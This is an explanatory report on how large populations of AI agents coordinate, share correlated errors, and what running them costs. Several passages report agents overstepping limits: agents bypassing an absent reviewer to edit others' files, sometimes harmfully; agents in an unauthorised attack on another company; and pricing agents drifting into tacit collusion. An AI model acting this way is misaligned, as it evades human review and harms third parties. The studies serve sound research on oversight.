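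With newer models, ordinary pairs still do worse than one agent, but better organisation can apparently remove this problem. *Relic* (2026) repeated part of the test with Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. One agent completed 26, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair using Relic's method of organisation completed 28. The organised pair completed more than twice as many tasks as the ordinary pair, but its lead over the single agent is too small to show that it was better. On the wider set of tasks, Relic's pairs succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the best published result from ordinary pairs.

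*CoCoBench* (2026) found a gentler decline in a different setting, where agents plan the movements of several robots. Average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while one much weaker model's success rate fell from 16.9 to 7.7 per cent. So more capable models seem to coordinate better, even though developers have mostly trained them to work alone.

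### How teams fail

Many failures come from the way people set up the team, so better models won't fix all of them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in 1,642 records of teams working in seven widely used software frameworks. It attributed 44.2 per cent of failures to system design, a category that includes agents disregarding their instructions, 32.3 per cent to misunderstandings between agents, including failures to ask for clarification, and 23.5 per cent to failures to check the result. The models studied are now old, so the proportions have probably changed.

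Each way of organising agents has its own weaknesses. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three examples from agents that estimated probabilities. When agents criticised each other's work, the group persuaded a correct minority to change its view. In a pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next, the last agent gave a confident answer although no agent had checked whether the earlier evidence was informative. Agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates.

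An orchestrator reduces some of these problems. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents forgot a fact they needed in 8.3 per cent of cases with an orchestrator and in 24.1 per cent when they worked in isolation. When workers exchanged messages with each other as well as receiving the orchestrator's instructions, the system became too complicated, and coordination failures rose from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent.

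All these teams worked for one principal. Agents that act for different companies face further difficulties, because each holds information that it is not allowed to share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that do not occur within a single team, such as an agent never discovering that another company's agent has the ability it needs.

### Two limits on size

If every agent can talk to every other, the number of possible channels between *n* agents is

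*n*(*n* − 1)/2

With a channel between every pair, 10 agents have 45 channels and 1,000 agents have 499,500. Nobody would organise 1,000 people so that everyone messages everyone else, and it would be impractical for agents too. If each of the 1,000 agents sent one 100-token message to all the others, every agent would have to read about 100,000 tokens before doing any work.

An orchestrator with 999 workers needs only 999 channels, but it would have to read 999 sets of notes, so in practice it would need layers of managers. If each manager passes on a tenth of what it reads, two layers leave the orchestrator with a hundredth of what the workers wrote. That is enough to count how many files contain an error, but it may omit a strange remark in one document that changes the meaning of the others.

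Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications and measured how many tokens they used. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This doesn't make eight the best size, because total token use rose with every agent added and the scaling measurements didn't cover the quality of the applications. Kim and colleagues' largest teams had nine agents, and one of the two models they tested at that size did best with seven.

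The other limit applies even if communication is free. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that run on many processors, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job. If a share *p* of the job can be split among *n* agents and the rest has to happen in order, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose the market report takes one agent 100 minutes, of which 90 are research that can be split among workers. Ten workers finish it in 19 minutes, about 5.3 times as fast. A hundred workers take 10.9 minutes and a thousand take 10.09, which is 9.9 times as fast as one. Adding agents can't bring the time below the 10 minutes needed for planning and writing. If the orchestrator needs longer to combine more sets of notes, a thousand workers could be slower than ten.

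Reducing the part of a job that can't be split therefore matters more than adding agents. If only 1 per cent of the job had to happen in order, a thousand agents would be about 91 times as fast as one. A human approval that takes half a day adds to the part that can't be split, and the client would not notice whether ten agents or a thousand had done the rest.

Amdahl's law limits how fast a population of agents can finish one job, but it doesn't limit how many separate jobs they can do at once. A thousand agents can write a thousand market reports for different clients in the time one agent takes to write one. Most of the economic value of a large population could come from jobs like these, which need little cooperation between agents.

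### Large cases

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows what agents can do with a large job that splits well. One engineer reportedly supervised about 50 workflows, which ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read all of it in the same 11 days, working eight hours a day, the engineer would have had to get through about 100 lines a minute without a break, so the supervision can't have consisted of ordinary reading. (Whether checking can keep up with such volumes is the subject of a later section.)

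A port also suits many agents unusually well, because the original program specifies what the new one must do, the code is already split into files, and anyone can run both versions and compare the results. The case is strong evidence that agents can do a very large amount of well-specified work in parallel, but much weaker evidence that they could do a job in which they would first have to agree on what to build.

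Anthropic's figures for its own staff are broader and harder to interpret. Its internal platform has run about 30,000 agents at once, and in September 2026 the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company produced this rating itself, using its own models. The 30,000 agents could have been one team or thousands of small, unrelated jobs, and neither figure shows whether fewer agents with the same computing budget would have achieved as much. Still, the rise since February is large enough that it very probably reflects some real change in how the company works.

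### Would firms made of agents outperform firms made of people?

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects far more from agent populations than these experiments suggest. He argues that if AI could do almost anything a person can, its main advantage would be that it is digital rather than that it is clever. A company can't copy an excellent human engineer, but it could make as many copies of an excellent AI engineer as it could afford to run. Training costs would be spread over all the copies, so it would be worth giving them very deep expertise. A company could also copy a whole team that works well together, or put a copy of the same manager in every department.

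Patel expects coordination to improve too. A central model could absorb what all the copies learn, and copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing messages, which he thinks would almost eliminate miscommunication. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than buying it on the market. If internal coordination became much cheaper, firms should grow much larger. He accepts that firms would still need profits and losses to learn when their plans had gone wrong, and says he is only 25 per cent sure that the picture is roughly right.

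A company can already start a thousand copies of a good agent in minutes, which is a real advantage over hiring. The claim about coordination has much less support. The agents in CooperBench were copies of the same model, but they still ignored each other's plans and broke promises. Sharing a model evidently doesn't give two agents a shared understanding of a job, since each has its own history and sees different files. Patel could answer that these agents had to communicate in text. Kim and colleagues also think direct exchange between models might change how teams scale, but agents in today's products mostly exchange text.

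A model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs gives a reason to doubt that copies would gain anything from a hierarchy. In *Introducing AI Agents*, Balsinde summarizes a talk by Talamàs and explains that the model builds on an older theory of why firms have managers. In that theory, every project runs into a problem of random difficulty, and a worker who knows enough to solve it completes the project. A worker who doesn't can ask a manager, which takes up some of the manager's time. Managers are worth having because they know more than the workers and deal only with the problems workers can't solve.

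For example, suppose workers can solve 60 per cent of problems, a manager can solve 90 per cent, and each request for help takes a fifth of the time a project takes. A worker needs help with 40 per cent of projects, so each worker uses 8 per cent of a manager's time, and one manager can support 12.5 workers. Together they complete 11.25 projects in the time they would take to complete 8.4 separately.

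If everyone is replaced with copies of an agent that can solve 60 per cent of problems, the workers pass 40 per cent of their projects up, and the manager can't solve any of them because it can solve only the problems the workers can. The firm completes 7.5 projects, but it would complete 8.1 if the manager worked on projects too. For this reason, no firm in Ide and Talamàs's model is a hierarchy made up only of AI agents. If the agents can work independently but can solve fewer problems than the best people, those people become managers of agents, as the engineer did in the port of Bun.

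The conclusion depends on all agents having the same fixed knowledge. A company can avoid it by using different AI models in an ordinary hierarchy, as the theoretical model defines it, with a cheap one for routine work and an expensive one for whatever the cheap one can't solve. This will usually save money rather than improve the work, since the expensive model could have done everything itself. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, orchestrated teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model.

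Copies of one model can also differ in their tools and in what they have read. An agent with access to a company's contracts can answer questions that another copy can't, and an agent that can run tests will find mistakes that the programmer missed. But one agent could use both the contracts and the tests, so this only justifies a team if a single agent can't handle everything. That is sometimes the case, as in the financial tasks, where teams did much better than single agents with the same tools and total budget. Different context therefore answers Ide and Talamàs's objection for jobs with more material than one agent can work through.

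Extra copies of an agent, like repeated runs of one agent, help only against random slips. If an agent is right 60 per cent of the time, two independent attempts would raise the rate to 84 per cent, provided someone could recognise the correct answer. But a thousand copies are no better than one at a kind of task that the model can't do.

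## What fails in a large population of agents that does not fail in one?

Agents in a large population tend to be wrong about the same things, so a thousand of them may be worth only three or four independent opinions. Agents that read each other's output can also pass on mistakes, and some cooperate in ways nobody asked for. The evidence for shared mistakes is strong, but evidence for the other failures comes mostly from small experiments.

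### Why a thousand votes can be worth three

The case for asking many agents goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that *n* voters (an odd number) choose between two answers, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, the sum approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right only 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

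Agents that share a model, or were trained on similar text, don't make independent mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Averaging *n* correlated votes removes only as much random variation as averaging this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent opinions and a thousand are worth 3.3. Adding more agents can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 3.33 here.

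The formula measures how much the vote varies, which isn't quite the same as how often it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large vote fails exactly on the questions where each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a model is right 85 per cent of the time on four-fifths of questions and 10 per cent of the time on the rest, perhaps because a popular website gets those wrong. One copy is right 70 per cent of the time overall, and a vote among a thousand copies is right about 80 per cent of the time. A million copies do no better. But if the model were right 55 per cent of the time on the difficult fifth, a large enough vote would almost never fail, despite the correlation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that in one standard statistical model, any positive correlation leaves some errors that no number of voters can remove.

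### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

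Accurate models often agree because they are often right, so a fair measure of their similarity has to allow for this. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the agreement expected by chance and still finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Part of this may come from the tests, since good models that give the right answer are all marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

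Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

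Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the apparent errors were reasonable minority readings. But on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. People share mistakes too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth four to six votes on the same kind of question.

The pattern also holds for professional questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model.

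Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right only about 75 per cent of the time, so voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. It can even beat the best one. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a vote among three automatic classifiers of speakers at council meetings was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three. About a quarter to a third of each classifier's errors were made by neither of the other two, so the vote could correct them.

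Models may also lack variety when a question has no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many models 100 open-ended requests and scored how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

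Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request always look fairly similar on this measure. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to show convergence. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some effect remains. The river also appeared in 80.5 per cent of Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, though they found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied. On this evidence, a client who asks five models for ideas will probably get fewer than five different ones. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, so these studies don't show whether five people would do much better.

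### When one model advises millions

A shared model changes how mistakes are distributed, even if it makes no more of them. Suppose a million people get tax advice every year, and on average 1 per cent of it is wrong. If a million advisers make independent mistakes, about 10,000 clients get bad advice each year, on different points. If one model advises everybody, its advice might be right for years, until it misses a change in the law and gives every affected client the same wrong answer at the same time.

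A second opinion is also worth less when both advisers run on the same model, because the second will probably repeat any mistake the first made and leave the client reassured. Advice that is harmless when one person follows it can cause trouble when everyone does, for example if a million investors are told to sell the same shares. The chatbots described earlier, which encouraged nearly every patient to have diagnostic tests, are a milder case.

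In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms filled the same job. Each ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, and sensible employers would also have agreed to reject them. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that shared screening can be good for applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people as they otherwise would and applicants with several offers can choose the one they prefer.

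The developer can correct a shared mistake for everyone at once. A tax office can also notice thousands of identical errors on tax returns more easily than thousands of different ones. These advantages help less when advice takes years to prove wrong.

### How an error spreads

Suppose an agent guesses that a market is worth €2 billion and saves the figure in a shared folder. A second agent uses it in a memo. A third, asked to check the figure, finds it in two documents. If neither document gives a source, the third agent can't tell that both figures come from the same guess.

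Errors can spread even when every agent reasons sensibly. In a model that economists call an information cascade, agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each does its own research, which points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and sees all earlier answers. Once one answer is ahead by two, the next agent has good reason to choose it even if its own research points the other way. So does every agent after it, and their answers add no new information. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

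0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²)

or about 16 per cent. A thousand agents that read each other's answers are then right about 84 per cent of the time, no more often than a majority of five that answered separately.

Whether real agents accept information they find depends partly on whether they can check it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four agents had short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store notes. Their prompts did not mention other agents. In one run, an agent saved its answer, 52, and another agent overwrote it with 77. The first agent looked again, noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52.

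Agents behaved differently when they couldn't calculate a value themselves. In this condition, Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing value in the store beforehand, without saying where it came from. Agents running on four different models found and used it, and both agents that needed a value submitted the correct final answer in 196 of 200 runs. A wrong value would have looked the same to the agents, but the values were correct, so the experiment measured how readily agents accept an unsigned note, not how far an error spreads.

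Discussion doesn't reliably stop an error either, because critics can talk a correct minority out of its view, as happened with the probability estimates described earlier.

### Cooperation that nobody asked for

Groups of agents can develop shared habits without a leader. In experiments that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published in 2025, agents met in pairs and earned points if both chose the same name from a list. Each remembered only its own recent meetings, yet the whole population came to use one name. Populations also developed preferences that agents tested alone didn't have, and a small group that always used another name could sometimes get the rest to adopt it. Such a convention could do harm if it concerned which suppliers to trust.

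Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether agents would cooperate without knowing they had partners. Two of the four agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both submitted the right answer in 48 of 50 runs, after finding each other's notes. Agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also read each other's notes in every valid run.

Agents running on other models hardly cooperated. An agent read another's note in 2 of 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 6 of 96 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none of 150 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro combined, mainly because the agents rarely saved partial results and so their partners usually had nothing to find. When the researchers supplied the missing value in advance, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash used it without difficulty.

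A small change to the prompt could also stop the cooperation. The prompt told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note in only 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50. A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment and got the same result. But when that researcher reworded the tasks, both GPT-6 Astra agents were right in only 13 of 50 runs. The original tasks also named the missing value, which told agents what to look for. The cooperation is therefore reproducible but sensitive to wording, and a developer could turn it on or off without noticing.

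Shared habits can also make agents interfere with each other when they use the same store, a problem that an agent with its own store can't have. In the rebuilt version, agents running on GPT-5 nano saved notes under the same generic names, such as "calc" and "temp", and overwrote each other's work. Most of their apparent cooperation came from agents reopening their own notes and finding other agents' numbers there.

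*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied cooperation that bypasses supervision. Two agents worked on separate tasks in one software project, and each could edit only its own files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer. The reviewer was unavailable for ten tasks in each test series. In 59 per cent of the series, the file's owner made such a change itself at least once during those tasks, although nobody had told it to help and it gained nothing by doing so.

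In some tasks, the obvious change would break something that an absent team relied on. In 44 per cent of the favours on those tasks, the owner made a harmful change even though a safe one existed. The share ranged from almost zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash in one version of the test. Each owner had permission to edit its own file, so checking individual permissions would not have stopped the harmful changes.

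In a far more serious case outside this kind of small experiment, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 took part in an unauthorised attack on another company.

### Agents that buy and sell

Agents that represent different people can also produce bad results without any of them malfunctioning. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in 2025, some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The customers' agents could find good deals when the search tool worked ideally, but did worse as the market grew. They also tended to accept the first offer they received. One shopper with this habit does little harm, but if most shoppers have it, sellers will compete on speed more than on quality.

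Sellers' agents may also keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two shops each pay £10 for an item that 100 customers a day want, and both charge £20. Each sells 50 and earns £500 a day. A shop that cuts its price to £19 gets all the customers and earns £900 that day. From the next day, its rival responds, the price falls to £11 and each shop earns £50 a day. Over two days, cutting the price brings in £950 and keeping it at £20 brings in £1,000. Any agent that looks two days ahead and expects this response will keep the price at £20, and a regulator will find no messages between the shops.

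Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models soon settled on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, without instructions to collude. Small differences in prompt wording affected how high the prices went. Real markets have more sellers, changing costs and new competitors, which make high prices harder to sustain. But if many sellers use the same model, each may predict the others' behavior more easily.

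### Mixed models, separate information and less contact

Mixing models helps less than people often hope. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. The five-model mixture described in the last section only slightly outperformed repeated answers from one model. A mixed panel is most useful when its members are about equally good, because weaker models can outvote a strong one.

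Giving agents different information is more promising, though less well tested. Rewording the prompt or making answers more random hardly changed the correlation in Kohli's panel, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it. Three of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test depended on a document or a recent ruling that the models hadn't seen. An agent with access to the source could have answered where 15 models failed together, although Manrique and colleagues didn't test this. If separate sources reduced the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1, a thousand agents would be equivalent to about ten independent opinions instead of three.

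A firm can also measure how its agents' errors correlate and set its approval rules accordingly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models on four tasks to work out how many models should have to approve something before it goes ahead. The best threshold depends on how the models' errors coincide and on whether a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection, so a simple majority isn't always best.

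Limits on communication work, but they also prevent useful cooperation. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, but in none when each agent was given a private store. Choudhury and colleagues found that removing the shared message channel cut the share of tasks with an unreviewed favour from 86 to 20 per cent. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer left the share at 61 per cent, because owners saw the requests and volunteered. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely, but those that needed help could no longer finish, which is the correct result for work that is supposed to wait for a reviewer.

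A gentler remedy is to show agents the damage. When automatic tests reported which earlier change had broken another team's work, the share of harmful favours on trap tasks fell from 44 to 21 per cent, and agents kept helping each other. This works only where a test can detect the harm.

To prevent information cascades, agents can answer before they see anyone else's answer. They can still compare their reasons afterwards, as long as the first answers stay on record. This takes little extra work and preserves whatever independence the agents have, but it can't create independence between copies of the same model that have read the same documents.

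## How many agents could be run, and what would they cost?

A single large AI company probably has enough chips to do the work of several million people on the tasks its agents can manage, though that estimate could be more than ten times too high or too low. At list prices, an hour of a leading agent's time costs very roughly $10 to $50. An employer should care more about the price of usable work, which depends heavily on how often the agent fails and how long a person takes to discover the failures.

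### From chips to workers

The number of agents a company can run is its computing capacity for running models divided by the capacity one agent uses. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* calculates this number for OpenAI and GPT-5 in 2025.

Epoch AI starts from an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. It assumes that 44 per cent of this runs models and the rest goes to training and experiments. Chips running models reach only about 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, so OpenAI could do about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages was about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

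Converting tokens into a number of workers is harder. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, that makes about 240,000 tokens a day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would match 80 million people. But a model may need far more tokens than a person for the same work. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would match 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

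The METR comparison is the better of the two because the person and the model do the same task, whereas estimates of thinking speed are little more than guesses. Aschenbrenner also arrived at 240,000 tokens, but for a whole week, which would raise the estimate from 80 million workers to 400 million. An older method gives only about 100,000 workers because it assumes that each one needs as much computing as a human brain, perhaps 10^15 calculations a second. Nothing suggests that a language model needs that much to debug a program.

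OpenAI's computing capacity has since grown to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to about 11 million if nothing else changed. Newer chips are also especially good at running agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article on Epoch AI's research, the world's stock of AI chips could serve 4.6 times as many agent requests in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while its peak speed was only 2.6 times as high. If the number of requests OpenAI's chips could serve grew at the same rate, 7 million workers would have become about 32 million in a year.

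This extrapolation is rough because OpenAI's newer models may be larger than GPT-5 or use more tokens per task. The 4.6 is also a modelled figure, and when Epoch AI checked its model against a real system, one of Nvidia's newest chips reached only about half the predicted throughput.

A company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario from 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. At the forecast's speed of 500 words a second each, they would produce about 58 trillion tokens a day, three times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. That quantity is believable, but the forecast also assumes that the copies will be superintelligent, and the number of chips is not evidence for that.

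### The price of an hour

Most employers will rent agents and pay by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the newsletter thezvi.

If an agent running on Fable 5.2 writes 50 tokens a second without a break, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost $7.20. The customer also pays for the conversation history sent to the model with every call. If the agent makes 20 calls an hour, each with a history of 100,000 tokens, that adds 2 million input tokens, or $16. The total is $23.20 an hour, so a million agents working 2,000 hours a year would cost about $46 billion.

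The cost of rereading is the least certain part of the estimate. Providers store (cache) the calculations for text that the model has already read, and charge much less when the same text is sent again. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached text makes up over 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. In one consultancy's logs, 96 per cent of the agents' input was earlier conversation. The table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

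| Assumptions | Output per hour | Rereading per hour | Total per hour | A million agents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens reread, no discount | $7.20 | $16.00 | $23.20 | $46 billion |
| The same, with 96% of input cached | $7.20 | $2.18 | $9.38 | $19 billion |
| 180 calls with a history of 262,000 tokens, all cached | $7.20 | $37.73 | $44.93 | $90 billion |
| First row in the fast mode | $36.00 | $80.00 | $116.00 | $232 billion |

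Epoch AI uses the same history length, 262,000 tokens, to compare chips. At that length, rereading the history costs five times as much as writing, even with the discount. The fast mode runs 2.5 times as fast at double the price per token, so the agent does more in an hour but each piece of work costs twice as much. An agent that spends half its time waiting for tests to run would cost about half as much as the table shows.

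The amount of human work an agent can do in an hour varies. If Fable 5.2 needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would use 180,000 tokens to do between 11 minutes and 1 hour 48 minutes of human work, and an hour of human work would cost $4 to $40 in output tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the same amount of work costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, and that an hour of a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100.

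Large projects can still be expensive. thezvi reports that 1,000 agents took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. At the hourly prices in the first two rows of the table, the work would have cost between $280,000 and $700,000.

### The price of an accepted result

An employer who rejects some of an agent's work has paid for the rejected work too. The average cost of one acceptable result is

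(run cost + checking cost) / acceptance rate

Suppose an agent's run on a freelance project costs $50 and checking the result takes $20 worth of a person's time. Fable 5.2's acceptance rate on the Remote Labor Index is 41.3 per cent, so each accepted project would cost $70 / 0.413, or about $169. The median project in that test cost $200 when a professional did it, so the agent would be slightly cheaper.

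At the same $50 and $20 per attempt, an accepted project would have cost $2,800 in October 2025, when the best acceptance rate was 2.5 per cent, and $443 in July 2026, when it was 15.8 per cent. Higher acceptance rates cut the cost about sixteenfold in the 13 months from October 2025, without any change in token prices.

The client's total saving is still small, because people have to do the projects the agent fails. With 100 projects, the client spends $7,000 on running and checking the agent, accepts about 41 results and pays professionals $200 each for the other 59. The total is about $18,700, compared with $20,000 for hiring people from the start. Running the agent again would help only with random failures.

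The $50 is an assumption that favors the agents if runs are long. It covers about two hours at $23.20 an hour, or five at the cached price of $9.38. Agents in the Remote Labor Index had up to 24 hours, and one that wrote continuously for that long would cost $225 even with caching, which is more than the professional charged.

Cheaper tokens also help only up to a point. If the run cost nothing, an accepted project would still cost $48, all of it for checking. If checking cost $60 instead of $20, the price would rise to $266 and the client would do better to hire a person. (How much checking agents' work needs is the subject of the next section.)

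### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents' tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. TechRadar reported $1,500 and $11,000 for September, and according to OpenAI the figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000 by October. These figures are based on the prices outside customers would pay, and running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less. At $2,400 a day, usage over a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000, far more than most professionals earn.

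Much of the spending comes from running several agents at once. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously. Each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, up from 0.5. Dividing $2,400 by those 45.6 hours gives about $53 per agent-hour, more than twice the first estimate in the table and close to the estimate for an agent with a long history. If 5.7 is an average, the true figure is probably higher, because the heaviest users pull average spending well above the median.

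The researchers seem to think the agents are worth their cost. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. But people who don't pay the bill have little reason to economise, and OpenAI's researchers may get more out of its agents than an ordinary firm would.

### Is the price of a finished task still falling?

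*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of input fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Prices in its data range from one cent to $150, so the median is a poor guide to what a particular agent costs.

The price of a fixed level of performance is a more useful measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A newer estimate by Emberson and Roodman, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is a factor of 13 a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

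Yet *The Price of Progress* also found that the cost of running the benchmarks had stayed constant or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Both findings can be true. If the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold in a year, a task that costs $50 today will cost $5 next year at the same quality. But a customer who moves to next year's best model may still spend $50 and get better work.

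*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the price of a completed task directly, by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests and adjusting for quality. It estimated a yearly change of +0.31, with an interval from −0.61 to +1.45, so the price could have been rising or falling. One reason for the uncertainty is that all the token counts date from July or August 2026, although 66 per cent of the observations describe earlier months. The estimates also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier, and they count only output tokens, which leaves out the rereading that makes up most of an agent's tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence that task prices have stopped falling.

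For routine knowledge work, the price of a fixed level of performance is the better guide, because a client's standard for a tax return or a market report changes little from year to year. Once an agent can meet that standard, the cost of each run should fall quickly. If a run cost $5, the price of an accepted project in the freelance example would fall from $169 to about $61. Work at the limit of what agents can do will probably stay expensive. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, up from 42.5 per cent for the best earlier Claude model, and thezvi attributes the gain essentially to spending more.

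### Memory, chips and electricity

Memory can limit the number of agents before computing speed does. Agents can share one copy of a model, but each needs its own memory for the stored calculations that represent its history. Suppose a group of chips has 2,000 gigabytes of memory, the model takes up 1,000 and each agent's history takes up 10. The group can hold 100 agents, however fast it calculates. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that chips serving agents can therefore run out of memory while much of their computing power sits idle.

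In a study summarised by Epoch AI, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. An agent running day and night would work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee. But keeping 33 million agents busy for a year would cost about $2.7 trillion at Fable 5.2's prices with caching. Unless prices fall a long way, customers' budgets will limit the number of agents before memory does.

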